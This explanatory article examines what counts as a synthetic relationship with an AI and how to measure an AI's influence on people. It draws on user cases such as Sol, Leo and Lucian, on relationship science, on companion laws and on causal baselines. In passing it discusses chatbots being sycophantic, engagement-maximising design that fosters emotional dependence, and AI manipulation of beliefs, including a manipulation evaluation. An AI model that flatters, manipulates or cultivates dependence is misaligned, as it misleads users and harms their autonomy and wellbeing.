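# Synthetic relationships and what counts as AI influence on human thought, feeling and action

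## What a synthetic relationship is and where the idea came from

A synthetic relationship is a continuing association between a person and an AI system in which the AI influences what the person thinks, feels or does. The term dates from 2024. It covers friendships and romances with chatbots and, as originally defined, long-term use of an AI tutor or therapist. Researchers disagree about what makes such an association a relationship and how to tell whether the AI has changed the person.

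Chris Smith, a trucking manager from Oklahoma, has made an AI he calls Sol part of his everyday life. Sol runs on ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. According to The Star's *He fell in love with an AI chatbot and proposed* (2025), Smith enjoyed the early conversations so much that he began talking to Sol "all the time". Then he learned that the software could hold only about 100,000 words before its memory reset. He cried for half an hour at work, concluded that this was love, and proposed. Sol replied yes. The attachment worried Smith's human partner, Sasha Cagle. By February 2026, as Jones (2026) reported in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*, he had given up his dates with Sol but still talked to it. He credited its advice and encouragement with improving his diet, helping him pay off debt, and making him more patient and a better partner to Cagle.

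Whether this is a relationship depends on how we define the word. Smith feels love, and the conversations have gone on for at least a year, but nobody has shown that Sol has anything at stake in them. It is no easier to tell what Sol has changed. The evidence is Smith's own account, and someone ready to pay off his debts may also be more likely to look for encouragement. He might have managed it with a friend or a diary, or alone.

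### The 2024 definition

In *Risks and protective measures for synthetic relationships* (2024), published in Nature Human Behaviour, Starke, Ventura and colleagues defined synthetic relationships as "continuing associations between humans and AI tools that interact with one another" in which "the AI tool(s) influence(s) humans' thoughts, feelings, and/or actions". Two of them, Ventura and Köbis, repeated the wording later that year in *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships* (2024).

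The association has to last, the two sides have to interact, and the AI has to affect the person. Affection isn't required, and the AI doesn't have to resemble a human or change in any way. A student who works with the same AI tutor for a year could therefore qualify, and Ventura and Köbis discuss tutors, therapists and AI managers alongside companions. Some later work uses the term more narrowly. The review *Relationships in the Age of AI*, for example, reserves it for AI companions that simulate human-like bonds. The wording doesn't specify how much influence is enough or how long "continuing" is, and researchers dispute both.

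The text is a three-page comment that makes an argument and reports no new data. Its 16 authors come from communication research, psychology, statistics, psychiatry, law and other fields. They wanted policies to deal with breaches of privacy, psychological manipulation and the erosion of human autonomy in particular. That purpose probably explains why the definition is so broad. A broad definition is useful for warning legislators, but a researcher who has to decide which of 500 survey respondents are in a synthetic relationship needs a more precise one.

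Ventura and Köbis describe the three risks. People tell these systems intimate things, and the systems store them, often without explicit consent. A system that someone depends on emotionally may be unusually good at steering that person's purchases or political opinions. And a person who regularly takes an AI's guidance may gradually hand over decisions they used to make themselves. All three risks get worse if the company behind the AI has interests of its own. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes bonds with AI as "layered" because the provider is a third party that shapes what passes between the person and the AI. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* notes that a provider may have an incentive to maximise engagement rather than the user's wellbeing, but it treats harms inferred from such incentives as hypotheses that still need testing.

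### ELIZA, social rules and one-sided bonds

The history usually starts with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines, though many people consider it the first chatbot. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a client's statements back.

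Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA* a simple program that scanned each typed sentence for keywords and used the highest-ranked one. Each keyword came with templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces. For example, in "It seems that you hate me", one template picks out whatever comes between "you" and "me", which here is "hate". The matching rule then adds stock wording to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If a sentence held no keyword, ELIZA printed an empty remark or, under certain conditions, returned to something from earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies" and ELIZA asks about a boyfriend mentioned in the opening lines, as if it had been listening all along. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* how they found an original printout in Weizenbaum's archives and got the program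 running again, so anyone can now try it.

The therapist's role was a clever choice because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. If you tell a therapist that you went for a long boat ride and they reply "Tell me about boats", you assume they have a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the background knowledge and insight that the speaker attributes to the listener. He hoped that explaining the program would dispel its magic, but that doesn't seem to have worked on everyone. According to a second-hand account by Richard Wallace, reproduced on Seton Hill University's website, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the conversation logs, which would be an early example of the privacy problem.

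People now call this habit of reading human traits into a program the "ELIZA effect". In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed it into a broader theory called "computers are social actors". *Synthetic Relationships in the Age of Generative AI* (Rashid, Mullins and Grover, 2026) summarises the theory as the claim that people apply social norms to computers that show human-like social cues. In a well-known experiment from Nass's group, people who had just worked with a computer rated it more favourably on that same machine than on a different one, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings. *Are Chatbots Better Partners?* (Ellerton, 2026) gives the everyday example that most people want to thank a system that has helped them. People show this kind of politeness even to a machine they have only just started using, so the theory helps explain why a first conversation with a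 chatbot feels social, but it explains much less about why somebody comes back for a year.

Researchers often describe lasting bonds with AI as parasocial, meaning that one side feels a bond that the other does not return. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described this phenomenon in 1956 among audiences of radio and television performers, where a viewer might feel close to a presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. *Human-AI attachment* applies the term to intimate bonds with AI and attributes part of their appeal to the absence of real-world social risk. The term fits imperfectly because a chatbot, unlike a presenter on television, responds to what each user says. This responsiveness may produce the "parasocial illusions of reciprocity" that *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* warns of in intense use of companion AI.

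The word "illusion" can mislead here, since many users know what they are talking to. In The Star's *The rise of digital love* (2026), Ray Djufril of the Technical University of Berlin reports that the users he surveyed of the companion app Replika all understood it was a chatbot but still treated it like a person with hobbies and struggles. He compares the bond to the one people have with pets. A man who goes by "Scott" told Sy (2025), in *The complications and risks of AI chatbot relationships*, that Serena, his AI girlfriend of three years, was "just code running on a server somewhere" but that her words still affected him. If these accounts are right, an AI can influence someone who has no false beliefs about what it is.

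### Companions, assistants and memory

An AI companion is a product whose main purpose is an ongoing social or emotional bond with its user. Replika and Character.ai are examples. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do many jobs, and some people also turn to them for company. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (2026) quotes the American Psychological Association's definition, which covers AI "specifically designed to simulate human companionship". It then names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as sources of companions, although their best-known products are assistants.

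The confusion is understandable, because people don't always use the products for what they were designed to do. Smith's Sol runs on an assistant. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* describes another case, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts whom Tait (2026) calls Vera. She began using AI in 2023 for jobs like counting the calories in her dogs' food. "I didn't go in to set up an AI companion," she told Tait, "it just kind of happened." By November 2025, she and her partner Theodore, a customised version of Claude, had said they loved each other. *Tool or Companion?* argues that no technology is inherently one or the other, and that design, interaction and the user's perception together determine which it is.

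The product type still matters when interpreting evidence. People who install Replika are usually looking for company, unlike people who open Claude to count calories. The two groups may differ in loneliness before they start using either app, so a comparison between them would partly reflect who chose which app.

Neither type of product could support much of a bond without some memory of earlier exchanges. A language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots, composes each reply from the text the software gives it. That text includes the conversation so far, up to a limit called the context window. Older material eventually drops out, and a new conversation starts blank unless the user or the software carries something over from an earlier one.

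Ayrin reached the same limit with Leo, her boyfriend on ChatGPT. FlowingData's *Falling in love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes Kashmir Hill's New York Times report on the case. The context window held about 30,000 words, or roughly a week of their conversation. The next version of Leo kept the broad outline of the relationship but lost the details. A fictional blonde named Amanda was now a brunette, and Leo was chaste until Ayrin coaxed him back to his old manner. She was distraught, as Smith was when he heard about his own limit. Both could still use ChatGPT, which worked as well as ever, but they were upset at losing a shared history and the character that had grown out of it.

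Personalisation gives the AI a character, with a name, a manner of speaking and a stock of private references. Another of Tait's interviewees, a software engineer named Rob, runs his girlfriend Lani on a platform he wrote himself, which draws on several language models at once. Lani's continuity over their 18 months together can't come from any single model, so it presumably comes from the persona and the record of what the two have told each other. Commercial products now offer more continuity too, and Ventura and Köbis credit improved memory functions with making conversations more personal and persistent. With memory, something a user confides in March can shape a reply in October. This turns separate sessions into a continuing association, and it also adds to the company's store of intimate material.

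### How to tell whether an AI made a difference

Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother whom Jones interviewed, considers herself married to Lucian, another companion on ChatGPT. She says that talking with it has helped her overcome the trauma of an abusive relationship, and that her family can see the change in her energy and attitude. She is also working with a human therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight. Her improvement might come from Lucian, the therapist, the passage of time or some mixture of these. It correlates with her use of the chatbot, but to show that Lucian caused it, one would have to know how Abbey would be doing without Lucian.

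Scott makes that kind of comparison in his head. He says Serena saved his marriage, because her company let him hold on until his wife got the help she needed. The claim may be true, but it depends on what would have happened to the marriage without Serena, which nobody observed.

Djufril's study found that people use Replika particularly often when they find their human partnerships unsatisfying. Unhappy partners may turn to Replika, or time spent with Replika may make a partnership worse. Something else, such as illness, may also strain the partnership and leave someone alone and more likely to use Replika. A survey taken at one moment would look the same in each case, however many people it included.

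Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assign people either to use the AI or to join a control group that does something else. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from the AI. Suppose loneliness falls by 8 points among people who talk to a chatbot and by 6 points in the control group. The chatbot's effect is 2 points. The other 6 would have come anyway, perhaps from the attention of taking part in a study. The meaning of the 2 points also depends on the baseline, which is the situation used for comparison. They would be a far stronger result if the control group talked to a person than if it kept a diary.

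Researchers can assign people to have a conversation with an AI, but they can't assign them to fall in love with one. Ventura and Köbis criticise many studies for covering only one-time interactions, in which participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Longer studies face another difficulty, the "reflection problem". Because the person and the AI keep adapting to each other, it is hard to tell which influenced the other, or whether both were reacting to some outside event. Ventura and Köbis propose that researchers build their own AI tools and adjust them on a randomised schedule, with some groups getting the adjustments late or in limited form. Comparing the groups would then isolate the effect of the AI's adaptation.

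The influence of a synthetic relationship can be measured through self-reports or records of behaviour. Smith's patience and Scott's rescued marriage are self-reported, but the statement that Vera's self-esteem has improved comes from text that Theodore generated when she pasted in Tait's questions. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as the minutes they spend in an app or the debts they pay. Ventura and Köbis expect such records to reveal a growing reliance that users fail to notice. Researchers still have to ask users whether they felt comforted or trapped, because a log of eight hours a day can't show that.

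Either way, the researcher has to choose a concrete measure for an abstract idea, a step known as operationalisation. Emotional dependence might be measured by hours of use per day, or by distress at the prospect of losing the AI. If Abbey reaches her target, her dependence falls by almost half on the first measure but might not change on the second, so two equally careful studies of her could reach opposite conclusions.

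The 2024 definition leaves its two main terms, "relationship" and "influence", open to interpretation. Anyone who wants to count Smith and Sol as a case has to decide when an association with an AI is a relationship. To credit Sol with Smith's patience or his paid-off debts, they also have to decide what influence is and which baseline to measure it against.

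## When a bond with an AI counts as a relationship

Most psychologists who study couples, families and friends define a relationship as Harold Kelley and his colleagues did in their 1983 book *Close Relationships*, which gave the field much of its vocabulary. By their definition, two people have a relationship to the extent that they influence each other, which they called interdependence. A later textbook, also titled *Close Relationships*, compares interdependence to ping-pong because how one partner acts, thinks or feels affects the other, whose response then affects the first.

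Kelley's group reserved the word "close" for relationships in which the influence is strong, diverse, frequent and long-lasting. You have a close relationship with a sister who talked you out of a divorce, minds your children and has phoned every Sunday for 20 years. You also have a relationship with a colleague you have argued with about the printer once a month since 2019, but the influence is too weak, narrow and infrequent for it to count as close.

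According to the textbook, a relationship needs actual interaction, whatever the people involved believe. John Hinckley Jr., who tried to assassinate President Reagan in 1981 to impress the actress Jodie Foster, was sure he and Foster were a couple, but she had never met him, so relationship scientists would say they had no relationship. The interaction also has to be particular to the two people. Buying milk from the same cashier every day doesn't create a relationship, because the cashier's job determines most of what you both do, and the cashier treats you much like the next customer.

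Unlike Kelley's idea, the definition in *Risks and protective measures for synthetic relationships* requires the AI to influence the person but not the person to influence the AI. Its wording closely resembles the American Psychological Association's dictionary entry for "relationship", which describes a continuing and often committed association between people who have some influence on each other's thoughts, feelings and actions. Starke and colleagues probably started from that entry or something like it. They kept the continuing association and the influence on thoughts, feelings and actions, but dropped the commitment and the requirement that influence be mutual.

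That suits their purpose, because they wanted to protect people and nobody is worried about Sol's autonomy. It also spares researchers from having to measure what happens to the AI. But one-way influence is common. Someone who types her mood into an AI horoscope every morning, and takes an umbrella because of the answer, would count as being in a synthetic relationship. The phrase "interact with one another" narrows this only a little, because the AI has to respond to her but she doesn't have to affect it.

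The AI tutor, which Ventura and Köbis include, is a difficult case for a different reason. The textbook gives student and teacher as an example of people whose roles dictate their behaviour, so a tutor that teaches fractions to everyone in the same way wouldn't qualify. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* instead treats teacher and student, or boss and employee, as types of relationship with their own norms. Its example is a chatbot that tells a lonely, depressed user that it can't discuss personal matters. This reply looks like a malfunction in a mental health app, but it may be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. The example is persuasive about norms, but it doesn't show that the user and the maths tutor have a relationship in Kelley's sense, because we also have expectations of cashiers without having that kind of relationship with them.

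### How chatbots do on Kelley's criteria

Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, go through Kelley's criteria one at a time. They accept that a person and a chatbot meet the minimal requirement of mutual influence, because what the person types changes the reply, and the reply can comfort or hurt the person. But the companies that make AI companions sell friendship and love, so the criteria for closeness matter more.

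Most of the evidence that chatbots strongly influence people comes from users of the companion app Replika. An analysis of more than 100,000 Replika reviews suggested that the app can affect users' moods, and some users have described changing their habits on its advice. Both findings depend on what users chose to report. Users have only a weak influence on the chatbot, since they can alter what it writes and little else. Smith and colleagues consider this a loss for the user as well, because people can benefit from making sacrifices for a partner and a chatbot has no tangible needs that would require them.

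The conversations are varied. When people with little experience of AI companions talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks, their conversations fell into 15 topics. Replika users discuss topics ranging from current events to sex. But these users only talked with the AI, whereas human partners also eat together, raise children and do chores.

Frequency is probably the easiest criterion for a chatbot to meet, and companies have a financial reason to make sure it does. Microsoft judges its companion XiaoIce by the number of conversational turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. In a survey of 19 Replika users, average use was between two and three hours a day.

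As for duration, 92 companion users reported that their current relationships had lasted about six months on average. That is short for a friendship, though it is a long time to keep using an app. Smith and colleagues add that duration alone isn't enough, because in a close relationship each exchange builds on earlier ones. The chatbots they reviewed were bad at building on earlier exchanges. On a Replika forum, users complained that they had to remind their companions of basic facts, including the user's name.

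Smith and colleagues expected technology to overcome the limits on memory and activity soon, and to a large extent it has. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, describe systems that can store earlier messages, retrieve them and contact the user on a schedule. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, concludes that the bond is a distinctive "relationship-like form" and lists a shared past among its features. A person and an AI still can't share a meal, but they can finish work together because assistants can now do more than talk, for instance write and run software.

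Cost still limits how often some people can talk to their AI companions. De Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, interviewed 11 people with AI companions who were important to them, and a few used a free version of ChatGPT that capped their daily messages.

These bonds also still lack mutuality, which Smith and colleagues considered the greatest difference from human relationships. Fabes and colleagues explain why. Suppose you tell a companion that your mother has died, and a week later it asks how you are sleeping. The software around the language model saved a note of what you said. When you next wrote, the software added the note to the text it sends to the model, and the model computed a reply from that text. The model itself did not change. If somebody deletes the note and the old messages, the companion has no record of her death.

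Fabes and colleagues call the change in the AI "configurative" because it consists of entries in files that anyone with access can edit. The change in the person is "constitutive", meaning it takes place in their nervous system. Even a companion's "good morning" is written when a timer or some other trigger prompts the model. Companies can also train later models on users' conversations, but one person's chats would make up a tiny part of the training text.

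Whether configurative change is enough depends on what the influence must affect. The textbook defines influence as an effect on how a partner acts, thinks or feels. A companion's replies are actions, and a year of stored notes can change them a great deal, so the influence is mutual under this definition. Smith and colleagues instead summarize the strength criterion in terms of influence on each partner's outcomes. An outcome has to be good or bad for someone, and nobody has shown that anything is good or bad for Sol. Between humans, the two definitions rarely lead to different conclusions, which is presumably why relationship scientists could use either.

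### Does the AI's side matter?

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that whether a bond with an AI counts as a relationship depends primarily on whether the user perceives it as one, and that whether the AI "feels" anything is largely irrelevant. They point to research on unreciprocated and parasocial bonds between humans. If you believe someone is your friend, the belief affects how you behave and how happy you are, even if the other person doesn't share it.

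One test of whether a bond with an AI counts as a relationship is whether the user perceives in the AI three features drawn from the psychology of human relationships. Interdependence means each side's behaviour affects the other's outcomes. Irreplaceability means the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one partner's place. Continuity means earlier interactions influence later ones. Ayrin was distraught when a new version of her ChatGPT boyfriend, Leo, lost the details of their history, so she had evidently perceived continuity.

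When Kirk and colleagues wrote, most chatbots started each conversation afresh and gave users little reason to perceive a relationship. They expected personalisation to change that. An AI that remembers you provides continuity, one that tailors its replies seems to respond to your influence, and one that has learned your habits over a year is hard to replace. They also expected people to rely more on AI that carries out tasks for them. AI memory has since improved and assistants do far more, so the conditions they described are now common.

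Their account explains why bonds with other absorbing technologies don't count as relationships. People in the UK spend almost five hours a day on their phones, but a phone mediates relationships with other people. Recommendation systems use detailed information about their users, and some people talk about "The Algorithm" as if it were a person, but most users feel no deep attachment to it. To seem social, a technology has to give social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and seem to be the source of a message rather than just a channel for it.

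Hinckley's case is a problem for the view that perceiving a relationship is enough for one to exist. He vividly perceived a relationship with Foster, and he was wrong. Kirk and colleagues can reply that they are discussing people who really do interact with an AI, whereas Hinckley never interacted with Foster. That seems right, but then their criterion depends partly on interaction. Perception could still distinguish between two people who use the same chatbot for an hour a day if only one of them considers it a friend.

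Perceptions also depend on how a company designs its product. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers varied how relationship-seeking an AI was. On average, participants still saw their AI as more like a tool than a friend, but the relationship-seeking versions moved their ratings about 14 percentage points towards "friend". This perception had formed after a week. If users' perceptions determine whether a bond counts as a relationship, a developer could create relationships by adjusting a setting. People do something similar when they make themselves more or less likeable. But this definition would complicate research, because the number of relationships could jump after a product update even if everyone kept using the product in the same way.

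Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, objects to the word "synthetic" because the person and the machine really do exchange messages, and each interprets them in whatever way it can. One of the two agents is synthetic, she writes, "but the relational dynamics are not." She counts Starke and colleagues among those who treat such bonds as unreal, synthetic or parasocial. Her objection is stronger against the name than against the definition, which doesn't imply that anything about the association is fake. The name need not imply that either, since synthetic rubber is real rubber.

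Banks prefers the term "machine companionship", which she and Li had earlier defined as an "autotelic, coordinated connection" between a person and a machine. The connection has to develop over time, and the person has to experience it as positive. It is autotelic if the person values it for its own sake, and coordinated if both sides help to build it. Banks deliberately leaves out what the machine is for, because a company can design a companion that nobody treats as one. People can also come to treat a machine designed for something else as a companion, as Vera did when her calorie-counting assistant became her partner Theodore.

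The definition is much narrower than the 2024 one. It excludes AI tutors that students use only for the sake of their grades, and people who have come to dread the conversations but can't stop. Starke and colleagues would surely want to include the second group. The autotelic requirement may also be too strict for ordinary companions. When Banks developed a questionnaire from the definition, the answers suggested two patterns of companionship, one of them partly instrumental, as many human friendships are.

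In *Synthetic resonance*, Fabes (2026) tries to explain how a bond can mean something to a person when only that person experiences it. The first of his three layers is coupling, in which both sides contribute something of their own. If a program only repeats the user's words, Fabes considers the exchange one-way, even though it looks like feedback. Once there is coupling, the timing, tone and structure of the exchanges can begin to fit together, which he calls coherence. He compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where rider and bicycle come to move together without the bicycle feeling anything. The third layer is attribution, in which the person explains the good fit in familiar terms, often crediting the AI with understanding or empathy.

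Fabes wants these relationships to help people grow, which requires the AI to challenge them by the right amount. He calls this challenge "productive friction", written κ, and places it in a band, κ_min < κ < κ_max. Below the band, the person isn't pushed to change, and above it, they get defensive or give up. This makes synthetic resonance a design goal as well as a description. The two are easy to confuse, but a bond can exist without being good for the person.

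The rule about mirroring is also hard to apply. ELIZA mostly rearranged what people typed, and it isn't clear whether its stock questions count as a contribution. A modern chatbot that agrees with everything falls somewhere between mirroring and contributing. Fabes predicts that heavy mirroring with little friction will convince users that the AI understands them better than people do. He attributes this to coupling, although pure mirroring isn't supposed to count as coupling. The framework needs a measure of how much the AI has to add.

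Some philosophers think the user is engaging with a fictional character. Joel Krueger and Tom Roberts defended a version of this view in 2024. On their account, the user takes part in an elaborate make-believe in which the AI has a life of its own, including things to do while the user is away. The user's emotions can still be real, as they are when people cry at a film. This explains how Scott could know that his AI girlfriend Serena was only code and still be moved by her words.

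But Anna Karenina can't answer you, and you can't treat her badly. Some of de Ruiter's interviewees felt guilt or remorse about how they had treated their companions. De Ruiter interprets this using the philosopher Peter Strawson's idea of "reactive attitudes", the feelings such as gratitude and resentment with which we respond to other people's good or ill will. We don't normally feel these towards objects. Her interviewees switched between treating the companion as an object and treating it as somebody, especially when something went wrong. A defender of the fictional account could fairly reply that people also feel guilty about what they do to video game characters. But that doesn't help with someone like Abbey, who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion Lucian and may not be pretending. And even if the companion is a fictional character, a user who quits their job on its advice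 has really lost the job.

### Four borderline cases

If a programmer works with the same AI coding assistant every day for a year, it changes what she does and probably how she thinks about software, so under the 2024 definition she is in a synthetic relationship with it. The definition's term "AI tool" fits the assistant perfectly, but it is an odd term given that people mostly use the definition for love and friendship. Under the textbook's conditions, the answer depends on whether the assistant has adapted to her or would treat any programmer the same way. Even if it has adapted, its influence isn't diverse enough for a close relationship. Banks would exclude it because the programmer values the code, not the connection. Fabes might include it, since he wrote his paper in sustained collaboration with a conversational AI and calls the manuscript an instance of his framework.

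A recommendation feed is a hard case for the phrase "interact with one another" in the 2024 definition. Your clicks change what the feed shows you, which in turn changes what you click next. This mutual influence goes on for years, and nobody else gets quite the same feed. The definition excludes the feed only if "interact" means something like conversing, or if an "association" requires a partner the person can address. Kirk and colleagues have a clearer reason to exclude it, because most people don't perceive a relationship with their feed. An advocate of the 2024 definition could use the same reason, but would be adding a condition that isn't in the text.

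The word "continuing" is a problem when an AI has a large effect in a short time. Imagine a man who talks to ChatGPT from ten in the evening until dawn about whether to leave his wife, leaves her the next day, and never opens the app again. The AI may have influenced him more than a year of small talk would have. But by the textbook's definition, that night was an interaction episode, because a relationship needs repeated interactions over a longer period. A policy that protected only people in synthetic relationships would therefore not cover him. Fabes could perhaps include him, since he says that the process can unfold within a single interaction and that people form meaningful relationships with bots that have no lasting memory.

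A companion's persona and its shared record with the user are better candidates for what makes it the same partner over time than the model it runs on. If the companion were the model, everyone whose companion ran on that model would have the same partner, which none of them believes. Fabes and colleagues point out that a companion with no name and one with an elaborate backstory differ only in their files if they run on the same model with the same settings. So when a company replaces the model but keeps the companion's name, persona and stored memories, the change is more like a new actor taking over a role than the loss of the old partner.

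Users' behaviour is consistent with this. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) surveyed people with AI companions and found that most preferred to stay on the same platform, while changing the underlying model was more common than changing platforms. The survey doesn't establish that those who changed models felt they still had the same partner. A new model with a different manner could make a companion unrecognisable even if every memory survived.

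The table applies each account to the four cases. Most entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Account | Daily coding assistant | Recommendation feed | One night of advice | Companion with a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 definition | Yes | Yes, if clicking is interacting | No | Yes, if the "AI tool" is the app or persona |
| Kelley: relationship | Only if it adapts to this user | Arguable | No | Yes, if the shared record survives |
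| Kelley: close relationship | No, too narrow | No, too narrow | No | Yes, if it was close before and the record survives |
| User's perception | Rarely | No, for most users | Unlikely without continuity | Yes, if it still feels like the same partner |
| Machine companionship | No, valued for its usefulness | No | No | Yes, if the connection continues |
| Synthetic resonance | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes, since the person supplies continuity |
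| Fictional character | No, unless the user gives it a character | No | Only if the user plays along | Yes, if the character is recognisable |

The companion with a new model fits the accounts best, although philosophers might have expected it to be the hardest case. The accounts differ most on the coding assistant. This matters for counting synthetic relationships because people who use AI for work could easily outnumber those who use it for company. A survey that applied the 2024 definition strictly would include both groups, and an average across them would not describe either group well.

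### How the law draws the line

Legislators can't leave the matter open, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law, both enacted in 2025, define the kind of product they cover and apply whether or not a particular user has a relationship with it.

California defines a "companion chatbot" mainly by what it can do. It gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. New York defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions,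 and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these three features with "and", so a system apparently needs all of them to qualify. New York exempts systems whose makers primarily design and market them for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

ChatGPT, on which Chris Smith's Sol runs, probably counts as a companion chatbot under California law, since it is clearly capable of meeting someone's social needs. OpenAI could more easily argue in New York that it designed ChatGPT for something else. The difference matters for people like Vera, who found companionship in a product she had opened for another purpose. California's approach fits such people better, but it also covers many systems that most users treat as tools. And because SB 243 doesn't define "relationship", a court applying it could end up relying on Kelley's definition.

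China's rules are now closer to the 2024 definition in one respect, because they require the emotional interaction to be continuing. The December 2025 draft covered services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and engage in "emotional interaction". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) put "and/or" between these conditions in its summary, which would make the scope very wide. The final measures apply to services that simulate a person's traits to provide *ongoing* emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

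The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. A coding assistant is therefore outside the rules, but it would lose that exemption if its makers had it regularly console programmers, even if it were still labelled a coding assistant. AI tutors, which the 2024 definition includes, are excluded on the same condition. The rules don't specify how long "ongoing" is or which exchanges count as emotional. In *The Precise Regulation of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), published in a Chinese social science journal, Dong and Wang also argue that the definition needs work, and they recommend combining a general formula with a list of examples.

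The effect of a definition also depends on the rules attached to it. In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence*, Xin (2026) compares the two American laws with the Chinese draft. She argues that the American approach lets users decide what form an artificial intimate relationship takes and intervenes only in extreme situations such as suicide or self-harm, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their connections with other people. The final Chinese measures fit her description. They prohibit providers from pandering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction.

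The Chinese rules for minors also depend on the kind of relationship. Providers may not offer virtual family members, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18. Latham & Watkins note that minors can still use other human-like interaction services, though those under 14 need a guardian's consent. A company that offers a 15-year-old a virtual friend therefore has to decide whether the friendship counts as intimate. The persona's official role may not settle the question if the teenager starts calling the friend a boyfriend.

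## What counts as influence

An AI has influenced someone if they think, feel or act differently from how they would have without it. Chris Smith credits Sol, his companion on ChatGPT, with helping him pay off debt. To check this, we would have to compare what he owes now with what he would owe if he had never talked to Sol, rather than with what he owed before they met, because he might have paid some of it off anyway.

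### The formula and its missing half

Call the outcome Y. It can be anything a researcher can measure, such as debt, hours of sleep or confidence in a belief. Y(1) is a person's outcome with the AI, and Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have had over the same period without it. The AI's influence on that person is the difference:

influence = Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe both terms. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Smith's Y(1) is on his bank statements, but his Y(0) is what they would have shown if he had never had Sol. He could delete Sol tomorrow and see how the next year goes, but that would show how he copes after losing a companion, not how he would have lived without ever having one.

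Experiments get round the problem by giving up on individuals. With random assignment, the control group's average can stand in for the missing Y(0), so the difference between the groups estimates the average influence:

average influence = average Y(1) − average Y(0)

A companion's average influence doesn't show how it affected each user. If it makes half its users 10 points more confident in some belief and the other half 10 points less confident, its average influence is zero, although it has influenced everybody. And Smith couldn't tell from an average of 2 points whether he is one of the people who benefited.

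### A belief that doesn't move

In an invented example, Nadia is 60 percent confident that her sister is avoiding her. She talks about it with an AI companion every evening for a month, and at the end her confidence is still 60 percent. Without the companion, her confidence would have fallen to 50 percent, while talking to a human confidant who enjoys hearing grievances would have raised it to 65 percent.

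| Baseline | Nadia's confidence under that baseline | The AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia a month earlier | 60 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| The same month without the AI | 50 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| The same month with a human confidant | 65 | 60 − 65 = −5 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the first row, unlike the other two, measures only whether Nadia changed. Her change equals the AI's influence only if she would otherwise have stayed the same, and she wouldn't have. The companion sustained a suspicion that was fading, although it encouraged that suspicion less than the friend would have.

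An AI can influence a belief without visibly changing it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, which defines persuasive output as output likely to convince people to "shape, reinforce, or change" their behaviours, beliefs or preferences. Reinforcement is a particular worry with AI companions because chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with the user whatever the facts. Ventura and Köbis warn that this could give each user a private echo chamber.

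Nadia wouldn't notice the reinforcement, because from her point of view nothing has happened, and even a large experiment could fail to detect it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They counted how many participants strengthened a belief they already leaned towards and how many switched sides. By that count, Nadia's belief has not strengthened, and it wouldn't have if she had dropped to 50 either, so the results wouldn't show the 10-point difference between those outcomes.

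### Choosing a baseline

Some experiments have data for more than one baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks, lists seven experiments on how AI changes what people believe or do, three of which include a human comparison. In one, people changed their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI and by 9 points after talking to other people, so the AI's influence was 8 points against the human baseline. In another, AI-written political propaganda moved readers by 21.2 points, while real propaganda by human authors moved them by 23. Although the AI propaganda changed many readers' minds, its influence was −1.8 points against the human baseline.

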